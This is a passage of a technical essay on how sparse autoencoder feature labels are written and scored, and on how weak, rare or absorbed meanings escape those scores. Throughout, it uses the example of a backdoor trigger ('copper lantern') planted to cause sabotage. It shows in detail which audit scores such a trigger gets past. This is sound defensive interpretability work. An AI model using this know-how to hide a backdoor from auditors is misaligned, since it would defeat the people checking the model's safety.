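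As evidence that little is lost by ignoring weak activations, Templeton and colleagues report that setting those below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They give no figure, and reconstruction error is a lenient test because it squares each omission. If the other errors are unrelated, dropping an activation of size *f* adds about *f*² to the squared error:

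$$\lVert f\,d \rVert^2 = f^2 \quad \text{when } \lVert d \rVert = 1.$$

Dropping an activation of 1 adds a hundredth as much squared error to the reconstruction as dropping an activation of 10. A later part of the model that uses the feature's value directly would lose a tenth as much. Weak activations could therefore matter more to the model's predictions than to the reconstruction.

A single strong activation probably still has more effect than a single weak one. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, in which a feature's effect on the predictions is nearly proportional to its activation. When they removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model predicted Arabic text less well, with larger effects where the feature had been more active. They think the same rule is likely to hold in larger models, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for it.

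### The argument that they add up

Even if each weak activation does little, there are a great many of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured their combined effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded, for every image *x*, an impact *I*(*x*), which averages the changes in the classifier's accuracy and loss. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and calculated how much of its total impact came from the top share β:

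$$\mathrm{TI}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact. The averages over all the neurons were:

| Images, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
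| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

These figures give both sides some support. The 100 images in the top 0.2% have nearly eight times the average impact, but they account for only 1.5% of what the neuron does. A label written from them would not cover the other 98.5%. Impact was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

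However, the calculation probably exaggerates the importance of weak activations. It adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of whether they helped or hurt, so small random effects accumulate instead of cancelling out. These neurons also respond to some degree to a large share of images, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens. Applying the figures to SAE features would require a new measurement.

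One neuron in the study, neuron 136, does have a clear secondary meaning. It responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most strongly would label it "snow" or "skiing" and have no reason to suspect that it also responds to dog-like animals. For another neuron, the images with weaker activations still showed birds, but of a different kind.

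The other argument for taking weak activations seriously is that they may add up in circuits, the chains of computation in which later parts of a model use features from earlier ones. A later neuron can combine many features at once, and in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, up to about 300 were active on an average token. Suppose that 100 features are active at strength 1 and the neuron gives them weights of equal size. Their contributions add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 10 (the square root of 100) if their signs are random, which is as much as a single feature at strength 10. A model could therefore respond to something that no single feature represents strongly, and an auditor who read only strong activations would miss it. This is only a possibility, and it depends on whether weak activations line up this way in real models.

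Quirke and colleagues trained dictionaries without weak activations by requiring every activation to be either 0 or 1. On average, the features became easier to interpret. But putting the dictionaries' output back into the language model raised its next-token prediction loss more than ordinary dictionaries did. Some features also fired very often. The most active one fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary dictionary fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fired, the gain in interpretability disappeared in the smaller of two models. In a single run on the larger one, a small gain remained (0.70 against 0.67 on a version of the detection score).

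Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations moved into the busy features. If so, the dictionary needs this information to reproduce what the model is doing, whether or not people can interpret it. However, forcing activations to 0 or 1 also erases the difference between moderately strong and very strong activations, so the rise in loss cannot be attributed to weak activations alone.

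The same study gives some evidence that hard-to-interpret features contribute to the model's performance. The researchers sorted the features of one binary dictionary by how well their labels scored, divided them into groups with about the same number of activations, and removed one group at a time. Each removal had about the same effect on the model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a larger effect. If poorly labelled features were mostly noise, removing them should have done much less damage than removing features with fairly good labels.

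On balance, ignoring one weak activation is usually safe, but ignoring all of them probably isn't. Auditors most need to know how often weak activations contain a distinct and dangerous meaning, such as evasive answers, rather than a weaker form of the main one, but there is much less evidence about this.

### Weak and rare are different problems

None of this helps much with a trigger that is rare but strong. "Copper lantern" activates the contract-date feature at about 9, in the same range as the contracts, so a researcher who examined only weak activations would miss it. The phrase would also have little effect on the average for its band. In the version of the feature without the evasive answers, the label would still fit about 99% of the passages in the top decile.

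Grading many individual passages, as Templeton and colleagues did, is more promising. A random sample of 1,000 of that feature's activating passages would probably include at least one of the two antique listings. A strong activation with a score of 0 should stand out, because strong activations usually fit the label well. But someone has to look at the exceptions themselves, because one bad score hardly changes an average.

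A trigger that is both rare and weak is much harder to spot. If "copper lantern" weakly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature, passages with the phrase would not stand out, because most passages that weakly activate the feature don't match its label anyway. Removing the feature's weak activations and measuring the model's average loss would not reveal the trigger either. Even if the loss rose by 10 on each of the two passages with the phrase, the average over a million passages would rise by only 0.00002.

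## What each scoring rule rewards

Nearly every score for a label is some kind of average, and an average over a million passages hides what happens in two of them. How much a label's score drops when it leaves out a rare meaning depends on the scoring rule, and the rules differ more than their similar names suggest.

### Four ways to score a label

OpenAI's original rule is simulation. The scorer reads the label and some passages, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly each token activates the feature. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens *t* in the test passages, with bars marking averages:

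$$r=\frac{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, OpenAI tested labels either on five random excerpts of 64 tokens or on five random excerpts plus five with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that including the strongest excerpts biases the score towards strong activations. Researchers accept this bias because including them makes the score less erratic, and because simulating hundreds of passages per feature would be expensive.

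Paulo and colleagues proposed detection as a cheaper rule. An SAE feature is silent on most tokens, so they argue that knowing when it is on or off should account for most of its variation, and that a good label is therefore one that sorts texts into two piles. The scorer reads the label and a few whole passages, five at a time in their set-up, and says which ones activate the feature. With $n_+$ activating passages and $n_-$ others, the score is

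$$D=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{n_+}+\frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{n_-}\right).$$

When the two piles are equally large, this score is the share of passages sorted correctly. Van der Ben and colleagues report an AUC instead, but with yes-or-no answers the AUC reduces to the same formula.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. Every test passage activates the feature and has some tokens in brackets. In some passages these are the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are picked at random. The scorer judges which passages are marked correctly, and the formula for *D* is then applied to the correctly and wrongly marked passages. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, EleutherAI's version uses 70 passages, seven from each tenth of the activation range, and marks five of each seven correctly and two wrongly. A label like "legal contracts"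 might do well on detection and badly on fuzzing, because the scorer can't tell from it which words in a contract activate the feature.

Purity, which comes from *FADE*, runs in the opposite direction. The scorer never predicts an activation. It rates how clearly each passage contains what the label describes, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). Researchers discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by how strongly they really activate the feature. If *C* is the set of ranks held by the *M* passages rated 2, and $m_k$ is how many such passages are among the top *k*, the score is the average precision

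$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac1M\sum_{k\in C}\frac{m_k}{k}.$$

It equals 1 when every passage that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than every passage that doesn't.

A label can do well under one rule and badly under another. Over 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. They also tried a rule called surprisal, which does not put any question to the scorer. It measures how much better a language model predicts a passage *x* after reading the label *z* than after reading a fixed stand-in label $\tilde z$:

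$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z).$$

The score measures how well this difference separates activating passages from others. Detection also separates these two groups, so what follows about detection mostly holds for surprisal too.

### One omission, scored four ways

Suppose the contract-date feature fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, 9,800 in contract dates and 200 in the phrase "copper lantern". Each of these 10,000 tokens is in a different passage, and all activate the feature equally strongly. The label is "dates in contracts", and the scorer accepts every contract date and nothing else. Real scorers make mistakes, but here only the label's omission of "copper lantern" can lower the score.

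Simulation over the whole collection gives a correlation of 0.99. The predictions are wrong on 200 tokens out of a million, and on 200 of the 10,000 that matter. For a feature that is usually silent, the correlation is roughly

$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2s^2}},$$

where $n_1$ tokens have the meaning that the label names, $n_2$ have the one it omits, and *s* is how many times stronger the omitted one is. Here that is the square root of 9,800/10,000.

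For detection, suppose researchers draw 50 activating passages at random and add 50 that don't activate the feature. Typically, one of the activating passages will be an antique listing with the trigger. The scorer rejects it and gets everything else right, so the label scores about 99%. Adding "and the phrase 'copper lantern'" to the label would raise the score by about one point. If the longer label also led the scorer to accept one listing for a brass lantern that doesn't activate the feature, the score would fall back to about 99%.

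This assumes that the test contains the trigger. The chance that it doesn't is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and in those tests the shorter, incomplete label scores 100%, so the longer label can at best tie. If the longer label produced one false alarm in every test, it would beat the shorter label in about 26% of tests, tie in 37% and lose in 36%. A researcher who picked whichever label scored higher would therefore discard the one that named the backdoor more often than they kept it.

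Fuzzing gives nearly the same result. Of the 50 correctly marked passages, about one has the brackets around "lantern", and the scorer wrongly rejects it, so the score is again 99%. If a listing is among the wrongly marked passages instead, the scorer rejects it because it contains no contract date. That answer is right only by accident, but it still counts toward the label's score.

Under purity, 98 contract dates and two listings mixed at random would score about 0.98.

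### When the omission shows

The rules give different scores once the trigger activates the feature more strongly than the dates do. If the trigger's activations are ten times stronger, the simulation score falls to 0.57, because correlation depends on squared activations. The 200 trigger tokens contribute 20,000 to the sum of squares, compared with 9,800 from the 9,800 dates. The detection and fuzzing scores do not change, because yes-or-no answers don't depend on activation strength.

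Naming the trigger phrase raises the simulation score only to 0.68 if the scorer doesn't know that the phrase activates the feature more strongly than the common meaning does, and so predicts the same activation for both. This weakens the argument for treating labels as on-off classifiers, because even a perfect one would explain less than half of this feature's variation (0.68² is about 0.46). Paulo and colleagues are probably right about typical features, but a feature with a planted trigger may not be typical.

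A simulation score can also favour a label that leaves out most of what activates the feature. Over the whole collection, the label "copper lantern" would score 0.82 for this feature and "dates in contracts" only 0.57, although "copper lantern" covers just 2% of the tokens that activate it. On OpenAI's mixture of five strong and five random excerpts, "copper lantern" could score above 0.99, because the strong excerpts would all contain the trigger and the random ones only a few weakly activating dates. OpenAI also rescaled activations so that the strongest became 10 and then rounded them to whole numbers, which makes this more likely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* criticises this method because one outlier can compress all the other values into a narrow range. If dates activated the feature at between 4 and 10 and the trigger at 100, most of the dates would be rounded to 0 or 1.

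The makeup of the test matters as much as the scoring rule. If half of the 50 activating test passages contain the trigger, the scorer accepts only 25 of them and the detection score falls to 75%, a drop that would be easy to notice. Random sampling would almost never produce such a test. Sampling equally from bands that cover equal ranges of activation would produce one if the trigger were ten times stronger, because all the dates would then fall in one band and all the listings in another.

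The table gives the scores for the description "dates in contracts" in these cases and for the version of the feature that fires on 2,000 contract dates and, about a seventh as strongly, on 20,000 evasive interview answers.

| Rule | Trigger on 2% of activating tokens, equal strength | Same, but ten times stronger | Trigger in half of the activating tests, equal strength | Evasive answers: common but weak |
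|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Detection | 99% | 99% | 75% | 55% |
| Fuzzing | 99% | 99% | 75% | 55% |
| Purity | 0.98 | 0.92 | about 0.5 | 1.00 |

Detection and fuzzing miss a rare meaning, however strongly it activates the feature, unless someone deliberately adds more examples of it to the test. Simulation and purity can expose a rare meaning if it activates the feature very strongly, but they penalize a label little for missing a weak one, even a common one. In the last column, the label covers only 9% of the passages that activate the feature, yet it gets a perfect purity score because every contract date ranks above every evasive answer. Only the detection and fuzzing scores show that something is badly wrong.

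"Copper lantern" at ordinary strength, in a tiny share of passages, gets past all four rules.

Larger tests would help, and detection is fast enough to allow some of this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that detection takes about 4.3 seconds for five passages, compared with 74 seconds for simulation. For a 95% chance of including a trigger that accounts for 2% of a feature's activating passages, a test needs about 150 of those passages, which takes roughly two minutes per feature. For a trigger that accounts for 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 passages and 43 minutes. Testing all 131,000 features in one layer at that size would take a single machine more than ten years, but dividing the work among many machines would make it feasible.

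### Vague labels and long ones

Labels can be wrong in ways other than omission, and the scoring rules penalize some of these errors only lightly. Suppose a feature responds to one kind of date but is labeled "dates", and 2% of the passages that don't activate it contain another kind of date. In a detection test, one of the 50 non-activating passages will typically contain such a date, so the broad label lowers the score by about one point. But half the test passages activate the feature, compared with perhaps 1% of passages in the collection. In the collection, about two-thirds of the passages containing a date would not activate the feature. The fuzzing score would not fall at all, because fuzzing uses only passages that activate the feature.

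Simulation has a similar weakness. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* recounts a criticism by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that broad labels scored well even when they were inaccurate. Their example was the label "stop" for a feature that responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop". They expected the problem to get worse as features became rarer and more specific. They proposed reporting both how many of the tokens that match a label activate the feature and how many of the feature's activations the label accounts for.

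Leniency towards broad labels can raise a label's score without making the trigger easier to find. A vague label is more likely to include rare meanings. "Set phrases in formal or commercial writing" arguably covers both the contracts and the antique listings, so it might earn the extra point. But an auditor who searches labels for anything suspicious learns nothing from that phrase.

A label that accurately lists separate meanings is much more useful, and here the usual rules do no harm. As the opening section mentioned, a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a feature with one, provided that its label lists all five. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* objects to this because researchers cite high scores as evidence that features are monosemantic, and the scores don't show that. Its appendix writes the common core of all these rules as

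$$P(e)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z),y(z))\big]-\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),y(z))\big].$$

Here *z* is a test item, such as a passage, and *y*(*z*) is what the feature actually does on it. The scorer's prediction from the label *e* is $p_e(z)$, an uninformed guess is $p_0(z)$, and *s* gives points for accuracy. The formula measures how much better the scorer predicts with the label than without it. It has no term for the number of concepts in the label. According to the appendix, a good result cannot prove that a feature has only one meaning.

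For someone checking the safety of a model, the objection matters less than the fact that $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over test items. If a clause about the trigger changes the prediction on 1% of the items, and each item is worth at most one point, the clause can add at most 0.01 to the average. An auditor would care far more about that clause than about the rest of the label, but the formula doesn't give it more weight. Scoring each meaning separately, one of the remedies discussed in a later section, would change the weights.

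### Ranking three passages

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that fires only on Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If researchers test a label on randomly drawn passages, the passages will probably mention neither. The label "Socrates" then gets perfect accuracy because the scorer always answers "does not fire" and is always right. Any other label about something rare would also get perfect accuracy, even if it were completely wrong.

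The example applies only to tests drawn at random from all text. There is about a 97% chance that the feature never activates in OpenAI's five random excerpts, which total 320 tokens, and the correlation is then undefined because the real activations don't vary. The detection test that Paulo and colleagues used avoids this problem because half of its passages activate the feature by design. If those were split evenly between the philosopher and the city, the label "Socrates" would score 75%. Detection is weak when the split is 98 to 2 in favor of the philosopher, because the same label would then score 99% despite missing the city.

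The paper's alternative is called DAME, for "Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation". The "dominance" part concerns which features to test and how to weight them. DAME ranks features by their average share of all the activation on a token and samples from each quarter of that ranking. The researchers applied it to more than 600 SAEs, with results that belong in the next section. The scoring rule itself works as follows:

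1. Collect the short passages on which the feature fires, and sort them by activation. A feature needs at least 80.
2. Show the 20 strongest to the label writer, which has to describe them in one sentence of at most 15 words and does not learn the activation values.
3. Form three bands from the rest: the next 20 passages (high), the 20 after those (middle) and the 20 weakest (low).
4. Pick one passage from each band and have the scorer put the three in order of activation, using only the label.
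5. Repeat this for 20 questions. The score is the share in which the whole order is right.

Guessing would give about 17% (one in six). Unlike detection, this rule uses the strength of activations, but only their order counts, so one extreme value cannot distort it.

The researchers tested DAME on 80 synthetic features whose correct labels they knew. Each feature responded strongly to one kind of scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. For each feature, they wrote a correct label and one that swapped "strongly" and "moderately", then compared their scores on 18 sets of three scenes. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A rule modelled on OpenAI's, which predicts activations on a fixed scale, did so for 67, and the rules based on detection and fuzzing did so for at most 22 each. Two of those rules scored the reversed label higher more often than the correct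 one.

This shows that DAME can distinguish labels that get the order of strengths right from labels that don't. It doesn't show much about omissions, because both labels in each pair named every kind of scene that activated the feature. The two labels also agreed about which scenes were on and which were off, so any difference in their detection scores could only be noise. A fairer test for omissions would compare a complete label with one that leaves out a rare meaning.

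To see how "copper lantern" would affect a DAME score, suppose first that the listings make up 2% of the activating passages and are spread evenly over the range of strengths. A scorer told only about contract dates would rank a listing last. This would be correct when the listing was in the low position, but wrong in the roughly 4% of questions where one was in the high or middle position, so the score would drop by at most four points. That is a larger drop than under detection, but still small given that most SAEs average around 60% under DAME.

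If the trigger were much stronger, all 20 passages that the label writer saw would be antique listings, and the label would describe only those. The high and middle bands would also contain listings, while the low band would contain contract dates. The scorer would correctly put the date last and guess the order of the two listings, for a score of about 50%. This isn't far below the averages of 62% to 64% that the paper reports for real SAEs, so nobody might notice that the label omitted 98% of what the feature does. The three bands therefore don't guarantee that a label covers a feature's whole range, though an auditor might not mind in this case because the label would name the trigger.

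The 15-word limit is also a problem for auditors, because a label writer that is short of space will drop the rarest meaning first. The limit is meant to stop labels from earning points by listing unrelated meanings, which makes sense for testing whether features are monosemantic. In practice, the labels exceeded it, averaging 23 words. When the researchers raised the limit to 30 and then 60 words for 28 of the SAEs, the average label grew to 29 and then 35 words, and the share of correctly ordered questions rose from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2%. If some of the extra words did name a rare meaning, the scores would hardly show it.

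### How far scores move by chance

So far we have treated scores as exact, but in practice they are noisy. A rule that in theory gives one extra point for naming a trigger can reward it only if a one-point difference is detectable above the noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured this noise on SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They labelled and scored each feature five times under all four rules, with a new draw of ten strong passages each time. In a separate experiment they kept the passages and reworded each label three times without changing its meaning. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

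$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The rest comes from the same feature getting different scores on different occasions. They count anything below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. Estimates can come out slightly negative when there are no lasting differences to find.

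| Rule | New passages: Pythia | New passages: Apertus | Reworded label: Pythia | Reworded label: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

When a feature was scored again on new passages, its two simulation scores were no more alike than those of two different features, and the same was true of its purity scores. Picking the ten best-labelled features by simulation score was no better than picking at random, because the top tens from two draws of passages overlapped about as much as random lists would.

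Simulation scores can vary between draws even when the label stays the same. In three of the five draws, feature 2208 in Pythia got exactly the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

Simulation may not always be this bad. The study describes it as a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt calls for only one number per text. A correlation over ten or so numbers is unstable. With ten texts and no real relationship, chance alone would typically move it about 0.3 above or below zero, close to the spread the researchers found. OpenAI's version uses several hundred tokens per label, so it should be steadier.

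Part of the noise also seems to be shared by all the features. The average simulation score in Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 over the five draws. If the draws had been independent for each of the more than 200 features, these averages should have been nearly equal. Apertus showed almost the same pattern, with averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Perhaps each draw used the same random seed for every feature and so picked passages at the same ranks. The ICC treats these shared shifts as unreliability, although they would not affect a comparison between features within one draw. Simulation scores may therefore rank features more consistently than an ICC near zero implies, though the role of chance in the top ten suggests only a limited improvement.

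Detection is the rule most likely to reward a clause about a trigger, and its scores are fairly stable when only the wording of the label changes. But the ICC of 0.82 to 0.93, combined with the spread of scores in the study, implies that rewording a label without changing its meaning typically moves its detection score by four or five points. These tests had only ten activating and ten other passages, so one changed answer could move the score that much. In a test of 100 passages, the typical shift might be about two points, which is still twice what the label gains by naming a trigger with a 2% share. Simulation scores are much noisier. With noise of about 0.3 per draw, a researcher who scored each label on separate draws would need about 7,000 draws per label to establish a gain of 0.01.

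So scores this noisy cannot reward a rare clause when researchers use them in the usual way, giving each label one score and picking the label with the higher score. A more careful comparison could reward it. Scoring both labels on the same passages removes most of the noise from the choice of passages, and reading the few passages where the two labels lead to different answers removes most of the rest. If "copper lantern" is among those passages, a person will notice it whatever the average scores are. A better scorer should also help, because the study used Gemini Flash, a small model well behind current ones, and a stronger model would presumably be less easily swayed by wording.

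### Doing without the label, or without the passages

Some of these difficulties arise because the score depends on a one-sentence description of the feature. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test needs no description. A judge sees five passages and looks for the one that does not activate the feature. This means that no meaning can be lost because a writer left it out, and a clear feature can't be mistaken for a confusing one because someone described it badly.

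The judge can still react only to passages that are sampled. If 2% of the activating passages contain the trigger, about 8% of the groups of four include one. The judge then sees two odd passages among the five, and if it picks the wrong one half the time, the score falls by about four points. A strong trigger would be easier to find here than under detection, because all four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation range. With 10,000 activating passages, the 200 that contain the trigger would make up a fifth of the top tenth, and 59% of the groups from there would include at least one. The score for the top tenth would fall sharply, but the other scores would stay the same and the average over all ten would drop by only about three points. An auditor would have to look at the tenths separately, and would then still need some description of the feature to search for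 it.

Paulo and colleagues propose another way out, which keeps the label but needs no passages that activate the feature. In intervention scoring, researchers turn the feature up by hand while the model continues a prompt *x*, and compare the altered text *i* with the text *g* that the model writes normally. The label *z* now describes the effect on the output, and its score is how much more likely a scorer finds that label after reading the altered text:

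$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_i\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_g\log p(z\mid g)\Big].$$

Some features looked obscure when judged by their inputs but had a clear effect on the model's output. One scored only 0.6 on detection, yet turning it up made the model write words related to reputation. Intervention scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because pushing any feature hard enough can make a model repeat the same few words, which are very easy to describe.

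If the contract-date feature helps cause the sabotage, turning it up during a coding task might produce insecure code, even if the auditor knows nothing about copper lanterns. But it might just as easily produce only dates, because the sabotage could depend on several features acting together or on the trigger's unusual strength. And if the feature only registers the phrase while other parts of the model cause the sabotage, turning it up would not reveal it.

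## Whether sparse dictionaries remove secondary meanings

Most of the difficulties with sampling and scoring would disappear if every feature had only one meaning. A label writer could work from a few examples, because every example would show the same meaning, and an accurate label would be complete. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely in the hope of getting such features.

An SAE can fall short of one feature per concept simply because its dictionary is the wrong size. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes this as a problem of matching features to concepts. If the dictionary has fewer entries than the model has concepts, it has to leave some concepts out or make some entries cover several. If it has more, some entries go unused or duplicate others. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. Training also doesn't settle on a single set of features. The paper cites an experiment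 by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features.

A rare pattern is less likely than a common one to get its own entry. The training loss is an average over tokens, so if activations are equally strong, a feature for the 2,000 contract dates removes about 1,000 times as much reconstruction error as a feature for the two mentions of "copper lantern".

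### A survey of 600 dictionaries

The DAME survey in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* covered over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs, mostly for models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared quarters of each SAE's features, sorted by "dominance", which means a feature's average share of activation and has nothing to do with its main meaning:

$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right].$$

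When the scorer used the labels to rank passages by activation strength, it got 61.8% of the rankings right for features in the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

This gap is very small, less than half a question out of the 20 for each feature. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 65% of the SAEs showed it individually. It was statistically significant in five of the seven SAE types, though only barely in one of them. The largest gap was 5.9 points, in BatchTopK SAEs. In the other two types, Gated and JumpReLU, the dominant features scored slightly higher. The paper suggests that the default settings may have left too many features active at once in those two.

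The DAME paper concludes that the dominant features are the least monosemantic. That may be right, but DAME tests whether a label predicts the order of activations, and a label can fail this test without omitting a meaning. On two SAEs where DAME found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found none. The paper treats this as a weakness of the yes-or-no test. The result could equally mean that the labels correctly identified which tokens activated the dominant features but not how strongly.

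Raising the word limit slightly improved scores overall but did not help the dominant features catch up. They trailed by 4.5 points with a limit of 15 words, 4.1 with 30 and 4.8 with 60. If dominant features just had more meanings than fit in a short sentence, extra words should have narrowed the gap. However, the label writer was given only each feature's 20 strongest passages, so it could not have used the extra words to describe a meaning that appeared only in weaker ones.

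The result also depends on which models are used. On six SAEs, the average gap was 11 points when the small model Mistral 7B wrote the labels and ranked the passages, and 19 when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did both. When one model wrote the labels and the other ranked the passages, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Results for larger models were also mixed. Dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is no more than expected by chance.

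For someone worried about rare meanings, how the features were chosen matters more than any of these figures. The usual set-up ran 1,600 passages of 16 tokens through each SAE and kept only features that fired in at least 80 of them, or 5%. The contract-date feature fires in 0.2% of passages, or about three times on average in such a sample, so the survey would have excluded it. Even when a feature qualified, the test used at most 80 passages, which gave a meaning with a 0.1% share about an 8% chance of appearing at all.

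### Dictionaries with known concepts

Nobody can check a feature of a real language model against a complete list of the model's concepts. The researchers therefore also trained 210 small SAEs, with 128 to 1,024 features each, on artificial data that they had generated from known concepts. For each feature, they used 25,000 examples to find the concept that best matched its activations. They then took 25,000 new examples and measured how often that concept was present when the feature fired. If *r* is this share and *p* is the share of all examples that contain the concept, the score is

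$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}.$$

A feature that fires only when the concept is present scores 1, and a feature that fires regardless of the concept scores about 0. The most dominant quarter had a lower average score than the rest at all six dictionary sizes. With 512 features, for instance, it averaged 0.084, compared with 0.108 for the rest.

Both numbers are low, which is more striking than the gap between them. If a feature's best-matching concept is present in 10% of all examples, a score of 0.1 means that the concept is present in only 19% of the examples on which the feature fires. The scores may be low partly because they count any activation above zero, however faint. Small SAEs trained on artificial data may also do worse than large ones trained on language models. But in this setting, training for sparsity clearly did not produce one concept per feature.

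On 105 of these SAEs, the researchers also tested whether features responded to combinations of concepts. The activations of the most dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept, 0.14 with the best pair of concepts occurring together, and 0.62 with the presence of either concept in a pair. A feature with a secondary meaning would fit the last pattern, since it would fire when either concept was present. But the test can detect only fairly common secondary meanings. If the contract-date feature were in this data, its containment score would be almost perfect, because its best-matching concept would be present 99.9% of the time it fired.

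### Absorption: a general feature with gaps

An SAE feature can also fail to fire on text that its label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced some of these failures to the sparsity penalty. They arise when one pattern always comes with another, as when the word "short" always comes with a first letter S.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. When it reads the word "short", both are present at strength 1. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

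- **Two features fire.** One stands for "starts with S" and the other for "short". Each has an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2α.
- **One feature fires.** The "short" feature's direction is a blend of the two original directions. The sum of those directions has length √2, so the feature needs an activation of about 1.41 and the penalty is 1.41α. The "starts with S" feature does not fire.

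A sparse dictionary can represent the word "short" with two features, a general one for words that start with S and a specific one for "short", or with the specific feature alone. Both options reconstruct the model's internal state perfectly, so training favours the second, which uses fewer active features. The general feature then fires on words that start with S, except "short", because the specific feature has absorbed its role for that word.

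Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a toy SAE trained on four artificial patterns. When the patterns occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one pattern, present 5% of the time, occur only with another, present 25% of the time, the feature for the more common pattern stopped firing whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of that pattern's occurrences.

The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1085 fired instead. Its direction matched "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. Removing feature 1085 made the model much less likely to identify the first letter correctly. After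 the "starts with S" part of its direction was removed, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The tests concerned first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. It is less clear how often absorption affects more abstract concepts, but the argument about the sparsity penalty applies to any pattern that always implies a more general one.

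Suppose a feature labelled "insecure code" fires on most security flaws but not on hard-coded passwords, because a feature labelled "passwords" has absorbed them. An auditor who monitored the first feature would miss those flaws. The second feature's label would also be incomplete, because the feature also signals to the rest of the model that the code is insecure. Texts that activate the feature would not reveal this omission, since they would all contain passwords, as the label says.

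### Sharding: one concept in several features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related fault called feature sharding, in which several features add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour at the start of a sentence, instead of a single feature for colour.

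The sparsity penalty does little to prevent this splitting. It penalises two features for firing on the same token, but the shards fire on different tokens, so only one has to be active whenever the concept is present. Splitting the concept also uses entries that would otherwise be unused, which lowers the share of features that never fire, another common measure of an SAE's quality.

The clearest example comes from an SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times. Adding either direction alone to the model's internal state at the end of 18 prompts, such as "His ultimate", made "aim" more likely as the next word in most of the prompts, and by similar amounts. The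 two features therefore had similar effects in this test, although their labels would describe different inputs. "Aim" was chosen after an exploratory search, so the test doesn't show that the two directions have similar effects on other words.

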